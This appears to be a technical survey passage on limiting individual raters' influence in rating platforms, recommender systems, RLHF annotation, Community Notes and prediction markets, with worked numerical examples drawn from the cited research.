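A platform also has to put people's ratings on a common scale, which is difficult when they have rated different things. Suppose four films have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters have seen the first three films, the other half have seen the last three, and everyone agrees on the true scores. Mehestan, an algorithm by Allouah and colleagues, has four steps.

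1. It stretches each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. The first group's ratings become 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 2/3 and 1. The groups now appear to disagree about the second film, which has 1/3 from one group and 0 from the other.
2. It compares the gaps between films that both groups have rated. Both groups put the second and third films 2/3 apart, so neither group's ratings need further stretching.
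3. It compares the levels. The first group's ratings of the shared films are 1/3 higher, so with enough voters the algorithm lowers that group's ratings by 1/6 and raises the other group's by 1/6. The four films now have ratings of −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which are the true scores on a different scale.
4. It takes the quadratically regularised median of the adjusted ratings for each film.

A dishonest voter could try to distort other people's scales in the second and third steps, so Mehestan uses a similarly limited average there. It sets the limit in each step to $L/7$ to keep the combined effect within $L$.

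Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan recovers unanimous views if enough people rate every item and any two voters can be compared, which requires a pair of items that both have rated and that each scored differently. A sufficient number of voters per item is

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2.$$

For the four films the gaps are 4 and 1, so with $L = 0.1$ the guarantee needs more than 1,280 voters per film. Halving $L$ doubles that number. It is an open question whether every resilient algorithm faces this trade-off. Allouah and colleagues also conjecture that no such algorithm can always recover the view of a mere majority.

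The formula seems to overstate what is needed in practice. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, a limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were malicious. When ratings were very sparse, however, Mehestan did worse than a simpler method, the median of each person's stretched ratings.

An adapted version runs on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and choose which one they would recommend more widely. According to *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), the site gives each user a voting weight of at most 1. The weight depends partly on whether the user's email domain makes it hard to open many accounts, and partly on whether other users vouch for them. When the site combines users' scores for a video, one user can move the result by at most 0.1 times their voting weight. Tournesol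 then converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100, where a change of 0.1 is about 10 points for a video near zero. A trusted user can still visibly affect an obscure video's score, but ten who agree can raise it from zero to no more than 71.

By September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11, far too few for Mehestan's guarantee about unanimous views. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that most users are not active enough. Tournesol therefore sets the common scale using the 100 users who have compared the most videos, among those who meet a minimum trust level. A system built to limit individual influence gives its heaviest contributors a special role because only they have compared enough of the same videos.

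The limit also applies to each video separately, so someone who rates 3,000 videos can move each of their scores by up to 0.1. A user with a consistent bias can therefore still affect what the site recommends overall.

### Letting the limit grow with a good record

A fixed cap treats reliable and unreliable raters alike. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) instead proposes a fixed limit on the net harm a rater can do, and lets a rater's influence grow with the good they have done. The method, called the influence limiter, works for a system that predicts how much a particular user will like each item. Other people's ratings change the prediction one after another. When the user rates the item, the system works out how much each change reduced or increased the prediction's error.

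A rater's credit is the total improvement their ratings have made so far, plus a small starting amount $c/n$. The algorithm reduces the effect of their next rating so that it cannot do more harm than their credit allows. Each account can therefore do net harm of at most $c/n$, and an attacker with $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ in total. This limit holds whatever fraction of raters are honest. Accurate ratings earn credit, so a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

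This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose $c$ is 1 and $n$ is 1,000, so everyone starts with a credit of 0.001, and each rating's weight equals the rater's credit, up to 1. If an honest rater's ratings would each reduce the error by 0.1 at full weight, their credit grows by 10% each time and reaches 1 after 73 ratings. To withstand a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the system must start everyone with a credit of one millionth, and the same rater needs 145 ratings. The information the system discards grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts.

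Resnick and Sami proved that any system that limits the total damage from $n$ fake accounts to $c$ must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. An attacker can submit random ratings, and for a while nobody can reliably distinguish a lucky guesser from an informed rater, so a system that limits a lucky guesser's influence must also limit an informed rater's. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything.

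Everyone loses almost the same amount of influence this way, so the loss is proportionally largest for people who contribute little. Suppose all annotators in the running example are equally accurate, and a developer could check every label and used such credits as label weights. With the numbers above, the first 73 labels from each person would together count as about 10 full labels. An annotator's 100 labels would count as about 37, while the heavy annotator's labels would still count as about 2,940. The heavy annotator's share of the total weight would rise from 30% to 53%. A developer worried about shared values or hidden biases, as well as deliberate sabotage, would still need a cap.

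The influence limiter also counts only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker could submit a rating that looks harmless by itself but misleads the system when later ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger for recommender systems than for markets, because attackers can often anticipate how a well-known algorithm will respond.

The influence limiter works best when the system can check the same rater many times. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considered large communities where only a few people know anything about each decision. In each round, two users meet and decide whether to interact, and each may gain or lose by it. The protocol stores a probability of interacting for every pair of users, starting at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm raises some of these probabilities and lowers others based on how past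 interactions turned out. The protocol can also filter recommendations by matching users with films or restaurants.

Christiano proved that any group of honest users does nearly as well as if its members had known one another from the start and interacted only among themselves. If each user has had $k$ interactions on average, each dishonest user causes the honest ones a total loss of at most order $k^{2/3}$. When $k$ grows a thousandfold, this bound grows a hundredfold, so the bound on the loss per interaction falls to a tenth of what it was. No protocol can reduce the total loss below order $k^{1/2}$, because the honest users need that much experience to identify the dishonest ones.

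The guarantee holds for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system without one group's ratings spoiling another's results. A single average score for each film cannot offer this. But the protocol only filters suggestions and does not find the best film among hundreds. It also does not guarantee that following it is in honest users' own interest. If only a tenth of the accounts are honest, the bound on the average loss per honest user is ten times as high as when all of them are.

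### Limiting one person's effect on a trained model

In a reward model, one person's labels affect millions of parameters at once, so limiting the movement of each score separately is impractical. User-level differential privacy offers a limit on the whole model. It requires that changing everything one person contributed has little effect on the probability of any training outcome. Formally, if $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ only in one person's contribution, then for any set of outcomes $O$,

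$$P(\text{outcome in } O \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome in } O \mid D') + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is tiny. Privacy researchers use this to stop outsiders from learning a person's opinions, but it also limits how much that person can influence the model.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ sets a stricter limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training produces a model with a particular bias when an annotator labels honestly. With $\varepsilon = 3$, that chance can rise to at most about 20%, whatever labels the annotator gives. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee allows the chance to rise to almost 100%, though the actual effect may be much smaller.

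Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measured how much such guarantees reduce the usefulness of the data. The obvious method is to flip some labels at random, but when a person gives many labels, each one has to be nearly random for the whole set to reveal little. With 50 labels per person and $\varepsilon = 8$, each label has only a 54% chance of staying unchanged. For an annotator with 3,000 labels, the chance is 50.07%.

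AUP-RLHF adds noise during training instead. At each step, it selects a random batch of annotators and calculates the average change that each person's labels would make to the model, so each person gets one vote per step however many labels they gave. If most of these changes are similar, the method drops the outliers, averages the rest and adds random noise. Because the remaining changes are close together, a little noise is enough to hide any one of them.

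Zhang and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 simulated users who each contributed 50 comparisons. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with those the same model produced before preference training. At $\varepsilon = 3$, every private method won less than half of GPT-4's comparisons, so training on the protected preferences made the summaries worse. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, AUP-RLHF won 39% at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 63% at $\varepsilon = 8$. In this experiment, preference training therefore helped only when the formal limit on one person's influence was very weak.

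AUP-RLHF needs more noise when the same number of comparisons comes from fewer users. With the total held fixed, raising each user's contribution from 5 to 50 comparisons increased the noise required at $\varepsilon = 3$ from 0.14 to 0.46. All users in these tests contributed equally, so the results do not show how the method handles one dominant annotator. Dropping outliers would help if that annotator were careless or dishonest, but it would also remove people whose honest preferences are unusual.

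### Removing the reason to lie

Even when everyone gives the same number of labels, one person can gain influence by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, which can be described using two qualities, detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first annotator values only detail and the second values only warmth.

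If both label honestly, a system that adds up their values chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first annotator instead labels as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail, this cancels the second annotator's preference for warmth, and the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The system then chooses B, so the first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. A contribution cap would not prevent this, because each annotator already supplies half of the labels.

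The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that under one existing method, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case reduce the average benefit to almost nothing, however many honest annotators there are. The annotator does this by claiming a strong preference about a quality that nobody, including the annotator, really cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ annotators will in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. With 71 annotators, that is 1.4%, and collecting more labels does not raise this limit.

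The proof uses a result about elections, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof voting rule, meaning one that gives nobody a reason to lie, must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter serves everyone else badly when they disagree with that voter, and choosing between two fixed options serves everyone badly when both are poor. Strategyproofness alone is therefore the wrong goal for a developer who wants to limit individual influence, because it allows one voter to decide every outcome.

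Their remedy gives better results but leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator's labels and estimates how uncertain each fit is. For each quality, such as detail or warmth, it takes the median of the annotators' values instead of the mean. It then chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case score, given the uncertainty.

If a third annotator joins the example and also values only warmth, a system that adds up the values will still choose B when the first annotator claims a dislike of warmth twice as strong as their liking for detail. Exaggerating has no effect on a system that uses the median, because the median value of warmth is 1 whatever the first annotator claims.

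This works only if the model can vary each quality independently of the others, which is a strong assumption. If making an answer more detailed always makes it less warm, annotators may again gain by misreporting. Under the assumption, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels per annotator, provided that the labels cover the range of possible answers well. If all annotators are honest, the loss compared with the best possible behaviour is, with high probability, at most of order

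$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of qualities, and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the labels cover the answers that the best model would give.

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more annotators join. The second comes from learning each person's preferences separately. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must give four times as many labels to keep this term from growing, so the total must rise eightfold. Reward models based on language models typically use thousands of features instead of the two qualities in the example. For the 70 annotators who gave only 100 labels each, a bound of this kind gives no useful guarantee.

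## The case for influence earned by accuracy, and the case for not pooling raters at all

Unlike a fixed limit, the influence limiter lets people earn influence by being accurate. But it checks their ratings against a user's later opinion, and an annotation dataset usually has nothing to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates from their answers alone.

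### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene had medical records in mind, where several doctors may judge the same patient and nobody knows who is right. Their method starts from a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and then repeats two steps. The first step treats the current guess as the truth and works out how often each rater errs. The second uses those error rates to improve the guess. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the second step as, in slightly different notation,

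$$P(y_i = k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k).$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label of item $i$, $z_{im}$ is the label that rater $m$ gave it, $\pi_k$ is the estimated fraction of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_m(z \mid k)$ is the estimated probability that rater $m$ gives label $z$ when the true label is $k$. Because the method estimates each rater's error rates separately for each true label, it can correct for a doctor who often calls healthy patients ill but rarely calls ill patients healthy.

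Suppose doctors A, B and C each judge whether 100 patients are fit for surgery. They all agree on 45 patients. A is the odd one out on 13, B on 21 and C on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that half the patients are fit and that each doctor errs equally often on fit and unfit patients.

If the majority vote is treated as correct, A is right on 87 patients, and B and C on 79 each. When A disagrees with both colleagues, the odds that A is right are $\frac{0.87}{0.13}\times\left(\frac{0.21}{0.79}\right)^2 = 0.47$, a probability of 32%. For each of those 13 patients, the next round gives A 0.32 of a correct answer and B and C 0.68 each, then recalculates everyone's accuracy, and so on.

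| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

From the seventh round on, A outvotes B and C together, because B and C agree on only 58 patients but each agrees with A on 66. The estimates take dozens of rounds to settle, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

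Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy can recover considerably more true labels than a simple vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, five expert and seven mediocre. With three labels per item, a majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When the chance of an error depended on the true label, Dawid-Skene's lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points.

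### When one rater defines the consensus

Dawid-Skene has no outside standard, so it estimates each rater's accuracy from their agreement with the other raters. This works poorly when one person supplies most of the ratings.

In the running example, suppose the heavy annotator is right 70% of the time and the other 70 annotators are right 90% of the time. One of the others also labels each of the heavy annotator's 3,000 items, and no two of the others label the same item. The two labels then match on 66% of the shared items. They would match equally often if the heavy annotator were right 90% of the time and the others 70%, or if the heavy annotator never erred and the others were right 66% of the time. No amount of such data can distinguish these cases, because each of the others can be compared only with the heavy annotator.

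The result then depends on the starting guess. If the developer starts from the heavy annotator's labels, perhaps because they are the most complete set, the first round gives that annotator an accuracy of 100%, and no later round changes it. The least reliable person in the dataset is therefore rated the most reliable. A modest number of items labelled by two ordinary annotators would reveal the mistake, since those two would agree 82% of the time.

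Extra labels do not help if they come from the same person. In Dawid and Skene's dataset, one anaesthetist rated each of 45 patients three times and the others rated each patient once, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020). Suppose that in a similar dataset, one doctor who is right 70% of the time gives the same answer three times for every patient, and four colleagues who are right 80% of the time answer once each. The first majority vote matches the repeated rater's answer unless all four colleagues disagree with it, so the repeated rater's estimated accuracy is 88% and the colleagues' is 74%. Within a few more rounds, the estimates reach 100% and 62%, and the final labels match the repeated rater's, so 30% of them are wrong. A majority vote with one vote per person would have been right 93% of the time.

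The method fails here because it assumes that labels are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as the method's key assumption. Three answers from one doctor are not independent, and neither are answers from three accounts that one annotator controls.

### Items with known answers, and more raters per item

The most direct remedy is to mix in items whose answers the developer already knows. If the heavy annotator labels 50 of them, the estimate of their accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 points, enough to tell 70% from 90%. Those items make up less than 2% of the heavy annotator's work. Testing the other annotators equally well would take up half of each one's work, so it makes sense to test the heaviest contributors first.

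In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) modelled a crowd in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of raters are reliable and the rest may give any ratings they like. They proved that a manager who personally checks a small number of items can still select almost all the good items with few bad ones among them. The number of checks does not grow with the size of the crowd or depend on $\alpha$. However, the raters have to do more work when fewer of them are reliable. If $\alpha$ falls from a half to a quarter, the bound on the number of ratings each person must give rises eightfold.

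Arithmetic questions have known answers, but these are hard to find for questions such as which of two condolence letters is kinder. Testing annotators on such questions has the same weakness as hiring annotators who agree with the researchers. An annotator can also pass every factual test and still be strongly biased on matters of taste.

Collecting labels from several people per item helps with accidental mistakes and lets ordinary annotators be compared with one another. It also multiplies the cost of the dataset, and it doesn't help if the extra annotators misread the instructions in the same way as the dominant one. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, point to evidence that some workers label maliciously, and *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) found that methods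 that infer answers jointly from everyone's responses can perform extremely poorly against such workers. The same study found that even quite inaccurate prior information about who is reliable improves results a great deal. Checking annotators' labels against a few known answers provides that information.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Where no correct answer exists, a developer can at least check whether people rate the same item consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this for two datasets of human feedback on AI in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found that one person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

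In one of the datasets, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that annotator's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. When the researchers drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, filtering out the inconsistent ones flipped the harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

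The result shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal in small samples, but not that the filtered labels are better. Prompts within one theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator who gives a mild question 10 and a dangerous one 90 looks inconsistent on this measure, while someone who rates the whole theme at 80 looks consistent. The higher ratings in the consistent half might partly come from people who call everything in a theme harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid judgment, and that nobody has yet tested whether such filtering improves a reward model.

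The filter could easily backfire as a defence against a dominant annotator, because someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would pass. The check does at least add little work for heavy contributors. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At a rate of 5%, the heavy annotator would get 150 repeats, while each of the others would get only five, far too few to judge their consistency.

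### How Community Notes discounts viewpoint

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, rewards a different kind of reliability. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The scoring algorithm models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,$$

where a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first term is the overall average, and $i_u$ is the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating that comes from a match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. The algorithm is not told anyone's politics, and infers the viewpoints from who agrees with whom. What remains is $i_n$, the note's general helpfulness. According to Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability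 of Community Notes on X*, a note becomes eligible to appear under a post only if this score is above 0.4. In their data, only 9.4% of notes had helpful status.

Suppose 18 left-leaning users rate a note helpful and 2 right-leaning users rate it unhelpful. A simple average would be 0.9. If the overall average is 0.5, viewpoints are +1 and −1, and the users have no general tendencies, the model fits these ratings exactly with a viewpoint term of 0.5 and a general helpfulness of zero, so the note stays hidden. If another note gets five helpful ratings from each side, its general helpfulness is 0.5 and X can show it. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, especially of the general terms, so actual scores are lower.)

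This protects fairly well against some kinds of heavy rater. A user who rates everything helpful ends up with a high $i_u$ and doesn't raise any particular note's score. If a user always supports one side, the model attributes most of that support to viewpoint. Each account can rate a given note only once.

But the algorithm does not cap how much one person contributes. The model is fitted to individual ratings, so a user who rates 3,000 notes affects the estimated viewpoints more than one who rates ten. A single rater can also easily shift the score of a note with few ratings. If one of the ten supporters in the second example switches to "unhelpful", the score drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and no longer exceeds the threshold.

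A rater from the less common side can have even more influence. If 18 left-leaning and 2 right-leaning users all support a note, its score drops by 0.03 when one of the 18 switches their vote, but by 0.25 when one of the 2 does. A very active user with a rare viewpoint could therefore determine the outcome for many notes without anyone breaking a rule.

X also requires raters to earn influence. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, a second round of scoring includes only people who have made at least 10 ratings and have a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. This favours those who are good at identifying notes that different sides will find helpful. It keeps out careless newcomers but has some of Dawid-Skene's circularity, because raters help produce the verdicts used to judge them.

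Many people acting together are a separate problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note unhelpful. X had already marked the note as helpful, but it lost that status about a day later. The timing suggests the appeal worked but does not prove it. The channel's owner would be the dominant source here, even with only one account.

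### Predicting each person's answer separately

All these methods produce one set of labels, although a question of values may have no single correct answer. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether one exists before choosing a method. Their model divides labelling errors into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable bias and temporary causes such as fatigue. They compare a version of the model that assumes one shared truth with a version that allows each annotator their own.

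If each person has their own truth, the developer can train a model to predict what a particular annotator would say. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns from that person's labels. The model combines it with its representation of the text, using a weight that depends on both, so an annotator's habits can matter more for some texts than for others. Training maximises

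$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, a_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label that annotator $a_i$ gave to text $x_i$.

Their methods improved predictions on six of eight datasets. One language model's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% on GoEmotions, a dataset in which 82 people labelled emotions in text. On a hate-speech dataset with about 60 labels per person, the embeddings made little difference. The same annotators appeared in training and testing, so the results do not show how well the methods work for annotators with no labels in the training data.

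In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer chooses a jury, for example twelve people with a certain mix of backgrounds. A model predicts how each juror would vote, and the predicted votes are used to make a decision. The developer therefore has to choose the weights openly, instead of letting them depend on who had time to label the most items.

In the first section, the long answer beat the short one with 58% of the labels, because the heavy annotator always picked it and the others picked it 40% of the time. If the model learned these preferences accurately and the developer weighted all 71 annotators equally, the long answer would get $(70\times0.4+1)/71$, or 41%, and lose. Unlike a contribution cap, this approach keeps all 3,000 of the heavy annotator's labels and uses them to predict that annotator's vote.

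The separation is incomplete, however, because each label still counts equally in the training formula above, and all annotators share most of the model. The heavy annotator therefore strongly influences how the model represents the text, which affects its predictions for every annotator.

### Few labels per person

Most annotators give too few labels to model well, which is the main practical difficulty. A developer can estimate one person's preference between long and short answers from 100 comparisons with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If only 10 of those comparisons concern tax, the standard error for tax questions is about 16 points. The heavy annotator's 3,000 labels give a standard error of 0.9 points, so the developer has the most precise estimate for the person whose influence they want to limit.

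Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, offer some evidence on how many labels are enough. They studied annotators who labelled pairs of sentences and explained their choices. A classifier choosing among four annotators identified the right one 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% of the time from a group of 50. People seem to have stable habits that show up within 50 answers. But these annotations included written explanations, which reveal far more than a click on the better answer, and recognising someone's style is easier than predicting their judgment on a new subject. Chen and colleagues also trained a small add-on to a language model for each annotator, which would be harder to manage for thousands of annotators than for four.

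Another solution is to use other annotators' labels to help model those who gave few. *QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a learned query for each annotator, which picks out the parts of an image or video that matter to that person. The queries interact, so patterns that several annotators share help to predict each one's labels. The model can then fill in the labels each person never gave, and the developer can build a consensus from the completed table.

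In one of their datasets, on emotions in video clips, three of the 13 annotators gave over 5,000 labels each and the other ten gave about 1,000 each, so three people supplied roughly 60% of the labels. If predictions filled in the missing labels, those three would have 3 votes in 13, or 23%. But the predictions for the other ten rely partly on patterns shared across annotators, and the three heavy annotators supplied most of the data on those patterns. They would therefore keep some indirect influence that a count of votes would not reveal.

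### Letting a user's own ratings decide whom to trust

A recommender system can avoid some of these problems because it knows something about the person it serves. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied systems that recommend products based on other people's ratings, some of which come from manipulators. They proved that for a certain class of algorithms

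$$\text{distortion} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the manipulated share of the data and $n$ is the number of products the user has already rated. Distortion here means how far the manipulated data shift the system's predictions, averaged over those $n$ products and measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability forecasts.

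The class consists of what they call linear algorithms, whose predictions come from a weighted mixture:

$$P = (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}} + r\,P_{\text{manipulated}}.$$

Whatever ratings a user gives, the mixture assigns them at least $1-r$ times the probability that honest data alone would. Its total logarithmic score over all $n$ ratings is therefore at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ worse, and its average score per rating is at most that amount divided by $n$ worse. The same reasoning gives the guarantee for a market of Kelly bettors, with a trader's share of the money in place of $1-r$. As the user rates more products, weight shifts to the part of the mixture that predicts those ratings better.

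If manipulators supply 30% of the data and the user has rated 20 products, the distortion is at most $0.357/20$, or 0.018. For yes-or-no predictions, Yan and Van Roy show that the fraction of correct predictions falls by at most the square root of half the distortion, which is 9.4 percentage points here. A system that would be right 80% of the time on honest data would still be right at least 70.6% of the time. To limit the loss to 5 points, the user must have rated about 71 products. The user needs about 21 ratings if manipulators supply 10% of the data, and about 139 if they supply half.

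The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know all the honest data. It limits only the average distortion, so they could still badly distort the predictions for one product. It also does not cover nearest-neighbour algorithms, which find a few users with similar histories and copy their ratings. A manipulator can stay among the neighbours by imitating an honest user on most products while promoting one. In Yan and Van Roy's tests on Netflix film ratings, the distortion of a nearest-neighbour algorithm was far above the bound.

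A chatbot could use the same idea by learning from each user's feedback which annotators that user resembles. But a new user has given no feedback, so $n=0$ and the formula sets no limit. The chatbot has to answer anyway, and its default behaviour comes from training against one combined score, so the developer still has to choose how much each annotator counts.

Keeping annotators separate makes that choice easier to examine, because the developer can try several sets of weights on the same data without collecting new labels. Equal seats are a natural default, but because each account gets a seat, an annotator with five accounts would get five. The heaviest contributor might also be hard to spot if their 3,000 labels were split across five accounts.

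## How concentrated judgments are, and whether heavy contributors judge better

Whether to limit one source's influence depends partly on whether heavy contributors are also the best judges. If they are, limiting them wastes information, but if they are only the busiest, their extra weight adds error. Prediction markets offer the most evidence, because every bet eventually wins or loses.

### How much the top contributors supply

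*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) analyses 1.14 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to August 2026. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) draws on trading records from Kalshi's election markets for the month before the 2024 vote. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted who wrote the Community Notes that other users rated helpful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early chatbot.

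| Setting | Largest contributors | Their share | What the share counts | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2022–2026 | Top 1% of 3.1 million wallets | 79.2% | Dollars traded, counting both sides of each trade | At most 50,000 |
| Kalshi elections, 2024 | 0.2% of users, with over 5,000 trades each | 78.7% | Dollars bought and sold | At most about 600 |
| Community Notes, 2024 to mid-2026 | Top 1% of authors | 36% | Notes rated helpful | Unknown |
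| Anthropic's comparisons, early in the project | About 20 crowdworkers | About 80% | Data collected | At most 31 |
| Video-emotion dataset used by QuMAB | 3 of 13 annotators | About 60% | Labels | About 7 |
| Running example | 1 of 71 annotators | 30% | Labels | 10.3 |

The "at most" figures are for the case where everyone in the top group supplied the same amount. Any inequality within the group would lower the effective number.

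In three of these cases a small group supplied about 80% of the input, but the groups differ greatly in size. On Polymarket the group is the top 1%, about 31,000 wallets, and no single wallet need account for a large share. At Anthropic the group was about 20 people, which made the dataset at least as concentrated as one with 31 equal contributors, regardless of how many others supplied the rest.

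The trading figures also overstate how much of the money at stake belongs to heavy traders. A trader who buys and sells the same $1,000 of shares a hundred times adds $200,000 to the total traded. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues note that their figure measures neither holdings nor net investment. On Kalshi, the traders with 78.7% of all dollars traded made only 39% of purchases by value in markets that pay if a particular party wins, and 35% in the two main presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf use the larger figure when they argue that these traders set the price. If a price is an average weighted by money staked, the smaller figures are probably closer to these traders' true weight.

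Trading totals also include wash trades, which are fake trades that inflate a trader's volume without changing their position. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in a set of Polymarket's geopolitical markets as wash trades. But one person can own several wallets, so totals for each wallet can understate how much that person trades.

Platform-wide shares are also a poor guide to any one market. When Hosseinzadeh and colleagues ranked wallets by money traded and again by number of events, only three wallets were in the top 100 on both lists. The trader who put $28 million on Donald Trump in 2024 accounted for less than a thousandth of the $41 billion traded on Polymarket over the whole period, but bet it all on one election.

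### Whether busy traders forecast better

Crane and Strumpf grouped Kalshi's traders by how often they traded. The return in the table is profit after fees divided by all dollars traded. The last two columns cover purchases of the two main presidential contracts, with every purchase counted equally. A group that pays 45 cents on average needs to win 45% of the time to break even.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of dollars traded | Return | Win rate implied by price | Actual win rate |
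|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 51.0% | 55.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

The busiest traders look like the best forecasters by their returns, but not by their win rates. As a group, they paid slightly more than their shares turned out to be worth, while people with two to ten trades won 6 percentage points more often than their prices implied.

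Most of these differences depend on a single event, Trump's victory. Users with one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. If each had bought one share and held it, they would together have lost 37% of what they paid. Had Harris won, the same purchases would have gained 66%, and the one-trade users would have looked like the best forecasters on the exchange. By the same calculation, the busiest group would have lost 2% with Trump's victory and 5% with Harris's. Because this result hardly depended on who won, it is weak evidence of how well the group predicted the election.

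Crane and Strumpf found that about half of the gap in returns between one-trade users and the more active groups comes from which side they bought. The active groups earned 46 to 62 cents more per dollar traded before adjusting for this, and 17 to 35 cents more afterwards. Their return calculation also pushes active traders' figures toward zero, because each resale adds to the dollars traded. A trader who makes $100 on a $1,000 position has a 10% return if $1,000 changes hands, but a 1% return if the trader trades that $1,000 ten times.

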